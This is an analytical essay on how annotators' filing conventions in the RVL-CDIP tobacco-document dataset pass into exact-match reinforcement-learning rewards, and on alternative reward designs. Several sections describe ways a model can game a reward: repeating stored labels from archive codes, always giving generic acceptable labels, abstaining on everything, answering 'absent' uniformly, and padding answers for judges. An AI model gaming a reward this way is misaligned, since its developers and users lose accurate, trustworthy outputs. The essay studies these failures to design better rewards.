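Ted Underwood, a literary scholar, uses statistical models to compare how different people have classified fiction. In a 2014 blog post, *distant reading and the blurry edges of genre*, he describes a model built to separate fiction from nonfiction using word counts. It had trouble with many of the same borderline books as human readers. Underwood didn't find this very surprising, because people had labelled the examples used to train the model. A model that is uncertain about the same cases as its annotators may have learned the shared concept, but it may also have learned where those particular people draw the line.

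Comparing groups of labels gives better evidence. *The Historical Significance of Textual Distances* (Underwood, 2018) used books that librarians had catalogued over about a century. Older catalogue entries often gave a novel a subject heading, such as "Detectives", as if it were nonfiction, while newer ones more often named a genre, such as "Mystery fiction". Underwood chose 20 genre categories and 12 subject headings and sampled 100 volumes from each. For each category, he trained a model to distinguish its books from randomly selected fiction with the same spread of publication dates.

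He then applied each model to the books from the other categories. If a model trained on "Mystery fiction" ranks the books under "Detectives" in nearly the same order as a model trained on "Detectives" does, the two groups of librarians were probably responding to similar things in the books. These two categories were close, but books with the genre label "Fantasy" were relatively far from those with the older subject heading "Fantasy".

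That difference may come from changes in the books themselves rather than from the librarians' habits. Earlier scholarship suggests that the detective story took shape sooner than modern fantasy and changed less afterwards. Matching the publication dates controls for general changes in English but not for changes within the genre. To separate the two explanations, both groups of librarians would have to classify the same books.

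Underwood also compared his measurements with how often librarians had put the same book in two categories. He warns against treating even the catalogue as the final authority, writing that "No single oracle can be trusted on that question." In *The Life Cycles of Genres* (2016), he applies the same principle to crime fiction. Some scholars put Agatha Christie in the same genre as the Newgate novels, early nineteenth-century stories about criminals, while others think genres constantly change or replace one another. Underwood groups books by where readers and critics received them and measures how similar the groups are, so he doesn't have to assume either side is right.

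This kind of test requires a record of where the labels came from. *Volume Metadata from Underwood, Distant Horizons, Chap. 2*, the published data for part of Underwood's later book, explains the source of its genre tags. If an answer key merges everyone's labels into a single column, nobody can train a model on one group's judgements and test it on another's.

### When everyone shares the habit

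Comparing annotators reveals only the habits that they don't share. Li and Cai state this limit mathematically. If we add any quantity to the true answer and subtract the same quantity from every supervisor's error, the supervisors' labels stay the same. In one of their examples, there are two possible worlds, and each of two supervisors gives the same answers in both. The student should give the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other, but no amount of unlabelled data can show which world it is in.

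Their remedy is to collect some clean labels, which are correct apart from random error. For letters and memos, the nearest equivalent would be judgements from competent people who learned to sort documents elsewhere.

Suppose every archivist in a country learned from the same textbook that a letter with a subject line is a memo. Testing an annotator against other archivists from that country would reveal no habit, but testing against foreign archivists or the office workers who wrote the letters might. A tester should therefore record where each annotator trained. If the foreign archivists and the office workers also called these letters memos, the tester would have little reason to call the rule a habit. On Miller's account, it would be how the community uses the word.

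## Sorting tobacco-industry documents with a label-based reward

Nobody recorded who labelled the scanned tobacco documents in RVL-CDIP or where they trained. The collection is still useful for tracing a disputed label from an archive to a reward, because one team has since reviewed all 400,000 labels and another has trained a language model on some of the pages with an exact-match reward.

### From the archive to the answer key

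The archive began in 1993, when an anonymous donor gave the University of California, San Francisco, documents from the files of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. In a 2002 article, Schmidt, Butter and Rider, who worked at the university, describe how it withstood industry pressure, scanned the documents and put them on the web in 1995.

Courts later ordered the cigarette companies to make documents available with metadata describing each one. In Day of Digital Archives' *13 million documents and counting* (2011), the archive's manager writes that the material came with duplicates and incorrect dates. The staff always had to choose between adding a batch as it was and spending time on its worst errors.

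This casts some doubt on Larson and Leach's view that library staff probably assigned the labels. If the companies' metadata included document types, some labels could be the companies' own, and company clerks may have defined "memo" differently than librarians did.

In 2006 researchers released about seven million of the documents as a test collection. Adam Harley and two colleagues built RVL-CDIP from it in 2015 by taking 25,000 pages for each of 16 categories. They chose the categories partly because the collection had enough examples of each. They also warned that the collection had "missing or erroneous tags" and that their categories overlapped somewhat. Somebody had assigned the index terms to help people find documents, and RVL-CDIP treats them as the correct answers for 320,000 training pages, 40,000 validation pages and 40,000 test pages.

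### How the audit defined an error

Larson and Leach had to write definitions before they could check any labels. They read 1,000 pages from each category, described what they found, and revised the descriptions when hard cases came up. Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages. Each batch they checked came from a single category, and they marked whether each page met that category's criteria.

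The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" answer but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so the team probably overlooked more errors than it wrongly reported. The team's kappa of 0.74 may overstate how well its members agreed on letters and memos, because the sample also included resumes, which are easy to recognise.

By these criteria, 10.5% of the labels are wrong. This total includes pages that fit none of the 16 categories (about 5.2%), pages that fit a different category from the stored one (3.8%), and pages that fit the stored category and at least one other (1.5%). Only the second group has a clearly better label. When a page fits no category, an exact-match reward can only encourage the model to guess the stored label.

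The error rate ranges from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. About half of the faulty letters fit no category. The team gave 3,878 of the others a new label, and 83.9% of those became memos. Larson and Leach also published the number of pages that moved between each pair of categories:

| Stored label and corrected label | Pages | Pages moved in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to memo | 3,253 | 92 |
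| Invoice to budget | 1,846 | 1,499 |
| Scientific publication to news article | 548 | 544 |
| News article to presentation | 455 | 19 |

Thirty-five times as many pages moved from letter to memo as from memo to letter. Careless indexers would presumably confuse the two categories in both directions, as seems to have happened with scientific publications and news articles, so this looks more like a rule than carelessness. Some of the indexers may have used "letter" for office correspondence in general.

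### One convention judged by another

Under the audit's criteria, letters typically have a letterhead and often open with "Dear". Memos include all inter-office correspondence, often with "TO", "FROM" and "SUBJECT" at the top. A note from one manager to another that opens with "Dear Bill" therefore partly meets both descriptions. The memo's form also changed over the decades covered by the collection. Larson and Leach say the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, and they expect that another team would draw it differently.

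Some of the 3,253 relabelled letters are probably ordinary memos that hardly anyone would call letters. For others, the indexers and auditors may each have followed a defensible rule. The totals don't show how many pages belong to each group.

The rule that puts bank checks under budget had a surprisingly large effect. If the 3.8% share of checks that Larson and Leach found among invoices holds for the whole invoice category, that category contains about 950 checks, roughly half the number of pages the team moved from invoice to budget. If the team had put checks under invoice instead, those 950 labels would have been correct and about 2,200 checks labeled budget would have been errors.

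Criteria based on a collection's contents can also make its labels look more accurate. *Beyond Document Page Classification* (2023) cites business cards in the resume category as an example of RVL-CDIP's ambiguous labels. Larson and Leach also found business cards there, but they included them in their description of a resume and so didn't count them as errors. The very low error rate for resumes partly reflects that choice.

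The criteria mention press releases under both news article and presentation, so a reviewer could accept either label. Larson and Leach later wrote definitions for language models that mention press releases only under presentation. The cigarette company's press release could therefore pass the audit as a news article, even though it would be a presentation under those definitions.

Larson and Leach acknowledge this problem and ask readers to understand the 10.5% as labels that are "erroneous with respect to these stated criteria". The audit is therefore good evidence that the original labels are inconsistent, but weaker evidence about what counts as a letter.

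### Why 98.8% is suspiciously high

The highest reported accuracy on the RVL-CDIP test set is 98.8%, for a model called LayoutLLM. A person who sorted the 40,000 test pages exactly as the audit's criteria require would contradict the key on the 1,166 pages the team relabeled, and so could score at most 97.1%. If they also gave no label to the 2,511 pages that fit no category, their score would fall to 90.8%.

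A model with 98.8% accuracy disagrees with the key on only 480 pages. Even if all 480 were among the 1,166 pages that the auditors relabelled, the model would have repeated the original label on the other 686, or 59%. The real share is probably higher, because some of the disagreements are likely to be ordinary mistakes on other pages. LayoutLLM's developers have not released the model, so nobody else can check which pages it disagreed on.

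Larson and Leach could examine LayoutLMv3, a slightly less accurate model that uses a page's image, text and layout. After training on the original labels, it gave the original label on 75.8% of the relabelled test pages and the corrected one on 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies gave the original label on 56.8% and the corrected one on 34.6%. LayoutLMv3, the more accurate of the two, was therefore more likely to repeat the labels that the auditors rejected. Burns and colleagues found instead that their larger students were less likely to repeat wrong labels, possibly because a small model's errors are harder to predict.

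Random mislabelling would not produce this result. By the audit's criteria, RVL-CDIP contains about 26,700 memos and labels about 12% of them "letter". If nothing on the page distinguished these from the other memos, a classifier would do best by calling every one a memo. The 75.8% covers every kind of relabelled page, not only memos labelled "letter", but it suggests that many pages contain clues to how the original indexers filed them.

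Duplicates are another possible explanation. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, such as the same order form filled in for a different order. If the training copy has the same wrong label as the test page, a model can memorize that copy and repeat its label without learning any general convention.

Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. About 48% of the relabelled test pages have a detected duplicate in training. Even if LayoutLMv3 had repeated the stored label on all of these, it would have had to repeat it on about 53% of the others to reach 75.8%. The 53% is a little high because the detection method misses about one true pair in six. Duplicates are also much less common among letters (11.9% of the test pages) than among specifications (82.2%), so they are a poor explanation for a learned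 convention about letters.

Placeholder pages show the effect of a convention more clearly because they contain almost nothing. Hundreds of images in RVL-CDIP read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" and state that a depository in Minnesota holds the material. Larson and Leach found the phrase "image not available" on 494 pages, 375 of which are labeled "advertisement". They trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including 11 with other labels.

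The label may even be correct for the missing document, but nobody could infer it from the placeholder. The classifiers learned that placeholder pages in this collection usually have the label "advertisement". An exact-match reward would encourage the same answer.

### Clues in the stamped codes

During the lawsuits, the parties stamped identification codes on the documents. These codes appear on about 92% of the pages. They don't indicate document type, but documents with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, possibly because companies filed and numbered similar papers together.

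Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, using features such as their position, format and digits. It chose the right category for 69% of the test pages, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Almost every code in their sample of handwritten pages began with the digit 5. The classifier did much worse on correspondence, recognising only 36% of the letters and 37% of the memos.

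Researchers erased the codes from the test pages to find out whether ordinary models use them. The accuracy of Donut, a published model trained on the original labels, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Image-and-text models that had never been trained on RVL-CDIP became slightly more accurate, so erasing the codes had not generally made the pages harder to classify. Blank-looking file folders were an exception for one of these models, because the code was among the few marks on them.

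Seven image classifiers lost 12 to 18 points on test pages with doubtful labels (those that fitted no category, fitted several or left the reviewers unsure), but only 2 to 4 points on the rest. When a page's content didn't support its stored label, the classifiers evidently relied on its place in the archive. The codes worked like the company letterhead in the earlier example of letters and memos. After training on the corrected labels, the same kinds of classifier lost at most 1.5 points.

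### What changes with corrected labels

Using a trained model to flag suspect labels would take less work than human review. Larson and Leach tried this with confident learning, which flags labels that a model gives a low probability. Across 11 models, the method found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the human reviewers had marked as wrong or unsure. It found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the 11. A model that has learned a filing convention gives high probabilities to labels that follow it, so those probabilities are a poor guide to whether the convention is right.

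Training on the corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on the corrected test set from 94.6% to 97.5%. On RVL-CDIP-N, a set of 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources, it raised accuracy from 83.7% to 97.2%.

Most of that second gain came from handwritten documents. Models trained on the original labels recognised between 16% and 31% of those in RVL-CDIP-N, while models trained on the corrected labels recognised 93%. The correction also removed pages without a clear category from the training set, so better labels may not account for the whole gain. The same research group chose the newer documents using its own criteria, which would favour a model trained on labels that follow those criteria.

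Another experiment separated local conventions from general knowledge without any training. Larson and Leach asked four language models to classify the text of each page. They gave the models either the category names alone or definitions based on RVL-CDIP, which mentioned, for example, that budget includes checks:

| Model | RVL-CDIP, names only | RVL-CDIP, with definitions | Newer documents, names only | Newer documents, with definitions |
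|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6% | 70.6% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3% | 63.6% | 85.4% | 81.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 54.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

The definitions improved Llama and gpt-oss by about six points on the old pages but made no clear difference to them on the newer ones. They made Qwen distinctly worse on the newer documents and didn't help Mistral on either set. Ordinary dictionary definitions gave Llama and gpt-oss almost no benefit on the old pages, so the improvement came from information about this collection's filing conventions. A model rewarded for matching the original labels could get more reward by learning those conventions, even though they would be of little use elsewhere.

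### Reinforcement learning on 1,600 pages

Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision model on these labels with an exact-match reward. They used 1,600 RVL-CDIP pages, 100 per category. GRPO compared eight rollouts for each page. A rollout earned 1 point for giving the stored category and up to 1.5 points for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags in the right order. The training also included a KL penalty.

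They also trained the same starting model with supervised fine-tuning, then tested both versions on original RVL-CDIP pages and on the newer documents of RVL-CDIP-N. In a separate experiment, they trained on only ten categories and tested on pages from the other six, with the names of those six in the prompt:

| Training method | Original test | Newer documents | Six unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
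| Reinforcement learning | 77.50% | 96.21% | 78.65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.62% | 94.23% | 43.23% |

Reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning on pages like those in the training set, but better on newer documents and unseen categories. Jungo and Fischer conclude that reinforcement learning comes closer to learning "the underlying fundamentals" of document classification, while supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise the training categories. That would mean reinforcement learning picked up more of the shared concept and fewer of the indexers' habits.

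The scores on the original test and on the newer documents are weak evidence for this. All the scores on the full original test are multiples of 1/160, so it probably had only 160 pages. If so, the two methods' scores differed by 13 pages, which could be due to chance. On the newer documents, they differed by about 20 pages out of 1,002. A rough 95% interval for that difference is 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points, without allowing for variation between training runs.

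The newer documents are also unusually easy to label. Larson and Leach included only unambiguous examples in RVL-CDIP-N and found enough of them for just 12 of the 16 categories. Presentation is one of the four missing categories, so the set can't be used to test whether a model would label a press release a news article or a presentation. A model that has learned how the indexers treated borderline letters can still recognise a clear letter, so high scores on these pages don't show which of the two explanations is right. The previous section described the same problem for annotators' habits in general.

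Both of Jungo and Fischer's models may also have had most of this ability before training. In Larson and Leach's tests, SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model that had never trained on RVL-CDIP, classified 93.1% of the newer documents correctly but only 54.0% of the original test pages. Another model that hadn't trained on the dataset reached 95.4% on the newer documents. Jungo and Fischer give no score for the Llama model before their training, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning improved its ability to apply the categories, left it unchanged or damaged it slightly less than supervised fine-tuning did.

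Problems during training suggest the same explanation. When Jungo and Fischer trained on all 16 categories, the reinforcement-learning model began to give its answer before its reasoning, and sometimes copied the reasoning again afterwards. They suspect that this instability lowered its score on the original test. A model that had learned less from the labels would also do worse on the original test pages but keep more of its general knowledge for the new ones.

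### The unseen categories

The experiment with ten categories is more convincing. This training run didn't have the same instability, and the two methods did almost equally well on the categories they had trained on, at 90.18% for reinforcement learning and 89.29% for supervised fine-tuning. Poor learning therefore can't explain why reinforcement learning did so much better on the other six. The difference on those six is also too large to attribute to the choice of test pages, even though there were probably only about 60 of them.

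However, the prompt named the six categories, which included email, invoice and questionnaire. A model that learned these words in earlier training can apply them without learning anything about them from the labels. When the prompt listed all 16 names, the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy on the six fell to 58.33%. A version trained with labels for all 16 categories scored 74.48% on the same pages with the same list, so training on the labels still helped.

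The supervised model had partly stopped following the list of categories in the prompt. Jungo and Fischer showed both models pages from the ten training categories but offered only the names of the other six, so the correct label was not an option. The supervised model still gave the correct label 76.79% of the time, compared with 9.82% for the reinforcement-learning model. The supervised model's low score on the unseen categories may therefore reflect a habit of answering with names from training more than lost knowledge of what an email or an invoice is.

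Applying reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning only partly undid this. Accuracy on the six unseen categories rose from 43.23% to 48.44%, and the model began to invent categories such as "appendix". The results suggest that the order of training matters, but they all come from one starting model and may not hold for others.

Reinforcement learning showed no advantage when Jungo and Fischer tested models on a different kind of input from the one used in training. A model with a general concept of a letter should recognise one from either a page image or its text. When they trained on page images and tested on the text alone, both methods lost 25 points. When they trained on text and tested on images, reinforcement learning fell from 71.25% to 25.00% and supervised fine-tuning from 81.88% to 43.75%. Missing or incomplete answer tags caused some of the first drop, so it overstates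 how much the model had forgotten about documents.

The results suggest that reinforcement learning preserved more of what this model already knew. This would not be surprising, because GRPO works with answers the model can already produce and the penalty kept the model near its starting point. But the experiments don't show that the model learned the shared concept from the labels while ignoring the indexers' conventions. With longer training on more pages, the exact-match reward would still reinforce any convention the model could predict.

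Jungo and Fischer also give an example in which the model's reasoning and answer both make sense but the stored label is different. They attribute such cases to annotation errors. During training, that answer would have received no reward for its category, however good the reasoning was.

The relabelled letters would provide a more direct test. If the 160 test pages were typical, the auditors replaced the labels of only about five, far too few to compare the two methods. Larson and Leach have published the corrected labels, so a researcher could train one model with each method on several thousand original letters and memos. Both models could then classify relabelled letters that have no visible codes and no duplicates in the training data. If the models did equally well on undisputed pages, but the one trained by reinforcement learning classified more of the relabelled letters as memos,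 that would be good evidence that it had learned less of the old filing convention. Other archivists would still have to judge those pages separately to show which are memos by more than the auditors' own rule.

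## Reward designs that keep the disagreement

An exact-match reward accepts one label per page and treats all others as equally wrong. Developers can avoid this by changing what the model outputs, what the answer key contains or what the program checks. These changes need different amounts of annotation, and most create new ways for a model to earn rewards without learning what the developer intended.

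### Rewarding a stated distribution

Instead of naming one category, the model can state a probability for each. Write s(j) for the probability it gives to category j, and suppose the key holds label k. The Brier reward, named after a measure that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is:

R = 2s(k) − Σ s(j)²

The first term rewards probability placed on the stored label, and the second penalises putting too much probability in one place. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each page, and a share q(j) of annotators would choose category j, the expected reward is:

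Σ 2q(j)s(j) − Σ s(j)² = Σ q(j)² − Σ (s(j) − q(j))²

The model can't affect the first sum on the right. The second is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and equals zero only when s and q are identical. The model therefore gets the highest reward by stating the annotators' shares. Statisticians call a reward with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

For the cigarette company's press release, with shares of 55% for presentation, 35% for news article and 10% for advertisement, three possible reports would earn:

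| Report | Key says "presentation" | Key says "news article" | Key says "advertisement" | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 35%, 10% | 0.665 | 0.265 | −0.235 | 0.435 |
| One third each | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 100% presentation | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.10 |

Full confidence in the most common label earns less than a report that treats all three labels as equally likely.

One label per page is enough in principle if the team assigns pages to annotators at random and keeps the individual labels. A scoring rule preserves only the disagreement that is in the answer key, so it can't recover what a majority vote has removed.

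GRPO can also distort the reward by dividing it by the group's standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes, using another proper scoring rule as the reward. In a simulation, ordinary GRPO pushed predictions to 1% when the true rate was below one half and to 99% when it was above. For a language model predicting the results of gene experiments, the calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy barely changed, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

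Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to more than two outcomes. They showed that, with large groups, the division moves the target from q(k) to roughly q(k)/σ(k), rescaled to add up to 1. Here σ(k) measures how much the rollouts' rewards vary when the stored label is k. Suppose the rewards on press releases vary half as much when the stored label is "presentation" as when it is anything else. Training then pulls the model towards 71%, 23% and 6% instead of 55%, 35% and 10%. Subtracting the group's average doesn't move the target, so developers who use a proper scoring rule should keep the subtraction and drop the division.

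### One answer with a confidence

A model can't list a probability for every possible answer to an open question, so *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) asks for one answer and a confidence c. The reward is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer matches the key and −c² if it doesn't. If the answer matches with probability p, the best confidence is p, and the expected reward is then p². For the press release, the expected reward is 0.30 for "presentation" and 0.12 for "news article". The model still gives the most common label, but it maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of 0.55, because 45% of annotators would choose another label.

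The reward has to count both correctness and calibration. If it counted only calibration, a model could answer "invoice" with zero confidence on every press release and never incur a penalty. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods allowed this.

The reward was tested on questions with some of the necessary evidence removed. Calibration error fell from 0.37 with ordinary RLVR to 0.03, at almost the same accuracy. On six other datasets it averaged 0.21, against 0.46 for RLVR. But the uncertainty in the main test came from missing evidence, and a reader can't tell from a confidence of 55% whether a page is hard to read or experts disagree about it.

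It also doesn't show which labels the other annotators would choose. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to list several answers, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset that accepts several diagnoses per patient, the average number of correct diagnoses among three answers rose from 0.65 to 0.77, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55% to 43%, a serious loss if most users read only the first. On another dataset, the confidences tended to add up to 1 even though the right answer was usually missing from the list. Confidences that add up to 1 would be harmless with a complete list of document types, except on pages that fit none of them.

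Other teams have had less success with such rewards. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a run in which the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The developers had done little tuning, however. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward remained overconfident on a set of mathematics problems and mostly used a handful of round numbers. Rounding lowers the Brier reward very little. For the press release, reporting 60%, 30% and 10% loses only 0.005. Training therefore has only a weak signal for correcting small errors.

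### Soft labels without reinforcement learning

Supervised training can reach the same target more directly. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on either majority labels or soft labels, which are the shares of annotators who chose each category. They used sentence pairs, politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs.

They report that soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' shares by 32% on average, but their scores for the three datasets correspond to reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and didn't clearly change on the other two datasets.

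The sentence pairs had 100 annotators each, but the politeness ratings had only 6.7 on average, so a team doesn't need a large group of annotators for every page. It does need many pages, because this kind of training takes thousands of examples with repeated human labels, which Ni and colleagues note most annotation projects don't have. A team could also train on individual labels drawn from the shares, and *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares this with training on the shares directly.

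Soft labels are probably the simplest choice for a classifier with a fixed list of categories. Reinforcement learning is easier to justify when the model should reason about the page before it answers, because nobody has to write example reasoning for it to imitate.

### Accepting any defensible label

A key can also store a set of defensible labels and reward any answer in it. If the set for the press release contains "presentation" and "news article", seven of the eight rollouts in the report's first example earn the reward. Each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38, and the "advertisement" rollout gets −2.65. Training therefore discourages "advertisement" but gives the other two labels the same advantage.

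The result depends on how the team builds the sets. Suppose three annotators label each page, and a label is acceptable if at least one of them chose it. "Presentation" is then acceptable on 91% of such pages, "news article" on 73% and "advertisement" on 27%, so the model still earns the most reward by always answering "presentation".

With 20 annotators, almost every set contains both leading labels and this preference disappears, but 88% of the sets also contain "advertisement". With 100 annotators, even a slip that each annotator makes only 2% of the time would appear in 87% of the sets. The team could require support from, say, one annotator in five, which would exclude most slips but also any view that only a few competent people hold.

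Li and colleagues used a set of this kind for film, book and music requests, accepting every title that anybody had recommended. The older method rewards one randomly chosen reply. Their models matched the score it reached after 2,000 steps in 25–53% as many steps. For one model, the share of comparisons without any signal fell from 55% to 12%.

A title that one person named counts as much as one that everybody named. This matters little for films, because 88% of the titles were named by only one person. It matters more for document types, because a user would want to know whether half the annotators defend a label or only one in twenty.

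A model can also exploit the sets by choosing the label most likely to be accepted. If annotators accept "presentation" for speeches, slides, press releases and product sheets, a model can give that answer whenever a page looks difficult and seldom be marked wrong. The problem is worse when the model can make up its own labels, since "business document" is true of nearly every page in the tobacco archive. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) notes that models often give images correct but generic labels, and it rewards them for being specific as well as correct.

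### Letting the model decline to answer

Another option is to let the model abstain. A typical reward is 1 for a match, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer matches with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. As He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, set out, this is better than abstaining only if:

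p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the model should call the press release a presentation. With λ = 2 the threshold rises to 67%, so the model should abstain. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the common choice of λ = 1 because it fixes the threshold at 50% however difficult the items are.

A model that is usually wrong early in training gets more reward by abstaining on everything than by answering. Once all eight rollouts abstain, their rewards are identical and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the KL penalty won't pull the model back, because its pull vanishes along with the reward signal. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the reward during training and lowers it when the model abstains too often.

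Abstention would suit the papyri that belong to none of the four types. It is less useful for a press release, because it would hide that nearly all annotators chose one of two labels. A developer could at least offer separate responses for an unreadable page, a page that fits no category and a page that fits several.

### Naming the standard in the prompt

A developer can also keep the exact-match reward and ask a more precise question. For example, "What type of document is this?" becomes "What type of document is this under the archive's filing rules?", with the rules included in the prompt. This makes the category stipulated.

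Suppose one archive files press releases as presentations, another files them as news articles, and the training data contain equal numbers from each. If nothing in the prompt or on the page identifies the archive, no policy can average more than 0.50 on these pages. A policy can score 1.00 if the prompt states which archive's rules apply, and it is not rewarded for treating either archive's rule as the general meaning of "news article".

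However, a model may ignore the named standard if doing so barely reduces its reward. If the archives agree on 95% of all pages, a policy that always follows one of them loses only 2.5% of the reward. The developer can increase that loss by including many contested pages and presenting each one under both standards. These pairs also make a good test, since only the name of the standard changes and the answer should change with it.

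He et al. studied a similar problem. Earlier researchers had put a confidence threshold in the prompt and increased the penalty for wrong answers to match, but the models behaved the same whatever the threshold was. He et al. attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The threshold had changed only the size of the gap between rewards, and the division removes that information when a group contains only two different rewards.

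They removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. When they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, though its accuracy fell short of 90%. A filing standard should be easier to learn in one respect, because it changes which answer earns the reward, and the division doesn't remove that difference.

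The main difficulty is finding a standard to name. Nobody recorded the original rules for RVL-CDIP, so a developer could only write "as the original indexers labelled it". The model would still learn the indexers' habits, but the developer would have described the standard accurately. Users who simply ask whether a page is a news article would still get an answer based on a standard they hadn't chosen.

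### Checking features instead of the name

Two annotators who disagree about how to classify the press release could probably agree that a company issued it, that it has no salutation and that it includes a press officer's telephone number. A developer can reward the model for reporting such features correctly, without rewarding it for naming the category.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built a system like this for questions about images. Each question comes with a list of criteria. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as a date, a language model extracts the value from the response and an ordinary program compares it with the stored value. The model isn't given the stored value during extraction, so it can't copy it. The same model, given a different prompt, judges the criteria that a program can't check.

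Checking separate criteria raised the average score on 15 tests above that of ordinary RLVR on each of three sets of training data: from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These gains are modest, but they show that the method is workable. Most of the tasks have agreed answers, so the results don't show how it would handle a disputed category.

A program can check some features of the Spanish mayor's letter to the treasurer, such as the sender, addressee, salutation and registration number, against stored values. The legal act is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether the mayor's sentence orders a payment or only asks for one. Yu and colleagues insist that the program should check "a value extracted from the response, not a judgment". A feature such as "Is this page news?" would break that rule and restate the dispute as a yes-or-no question.

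A model can also earn much of the reward by giving the same answer for every feature. If eight of ten features are absent from a typical page, a model that always answers "absent" earns 80% of the reward. Yu and colleagues mark some criteria as essential and give no reward when a response fails one of them. This would help if the developer chose features that vary between pages as the essential ones.

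The list of features favours some views of genre over others. Duranti could supply much of it from diplomatics, but Miller would object that salutations and telephone numbers don't show what people use the document for. The features also may not add up to a definition of "news article". But an archive can apply its own rule to them and change the rule later without retraining the model.

### Rubrics and panels of judges

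When too few criteria are checkable, a language model can judge the whole response. The judge receives a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria, and returns a score that serves as the reward. Meta also used this method for part of its moderation models' reward. For the press release, a rubric could give credit for mentioning who issued the page and explaining why other labels are defensible.

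The judge then replaces the annotator, and its own tendencies affect the reward as the annotator's did. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and identical rubrics. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. The choice of judge could thus affect the score about as much as the training itself.

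They then used two judges at once. Averaging the scores of one pair gave 0.307, between the results for each judge alone. The researchers next removed the learning signal from rollouts on which the judges strongly disagreed by replacing each rollout's reward with the average reward of the remaining rollouts in the group. This raised the result to 0.347. Another pair reached 0.364 with more weight given to whichever judge was more certain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that could be due to chance.

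The medical gain is also less certain than it looks. Removing 5% of the rollouts raised the score on a sample of the questions from 0.314 to 0.330, but removing 2% lowered it to 0.273 and removing 9% lowered it to 0.301. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs contributed to the results. The researchers also used some of the test questions to choose the 5% setting.

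When a category is disputed, this method would probably drop the disputed answers. Suppose two judges, one sorting by layout and the other by authorship, rate eight rollouts on the press release. They disagree strongly about the five that answer "presentation" and the two that answer "news article", but both reject the one that answers "invoice". The program replaces the first seven rewards with the average of the rest, which is the reward for "invoice". All eight rewards are then equal, so the model learns nothing from the page, and even the plainly wrong answer is not penalized.

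This is less harmful than an exact-match reward, but the model keeps whatever preference it had before and doesn't learn that the page is disputed. The method also can't distinguish a dispute from a judge's mistake. The judges' disagreement removed about 24% of the rollouts in the science training, where many questions presumably have a right answer. The researchers warn that a single judge that correctly spots a safety problem could lose its influence this way.

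As with human annotators, agreement between judges means less when they share errors. Suppose two judges each give a wrong verdict on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and about 6% of the agreed verdicts are wrong. If they are both wrong on 12% of the questions, they agree on 84%, and about 14% of the agreed verdicts are wrong. The second pair looks more reliable because it disagrees less, but its agreed verdicts are less accurate.

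Liu, Harrington and colleagues chose judges from different companies, which should help, but their results show a shared preference for longer answers. The untrained model's answers averaged about 1,600 characters. After training with any of four single judges, they averaged between 3,000 and 4,700. With one of these judges, a length penalty kept the answers near 1,800 characters without lowering the score, so most of the extra text was unnecessary. Dropping the rollouts on which judges disagree can't correct this preference, because the judges share it.

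### What the designs cost

Several of these designs reduce the work of labelling but require more work elsewhere, such as writing rules or checking judges:

| Design | Annotation cost | What the model learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution | One unmerged label per page in principle, from randomly assigned annotators | How often annotators would choose each label | Needs changes to GRPO, and stated confidence may stay too high |
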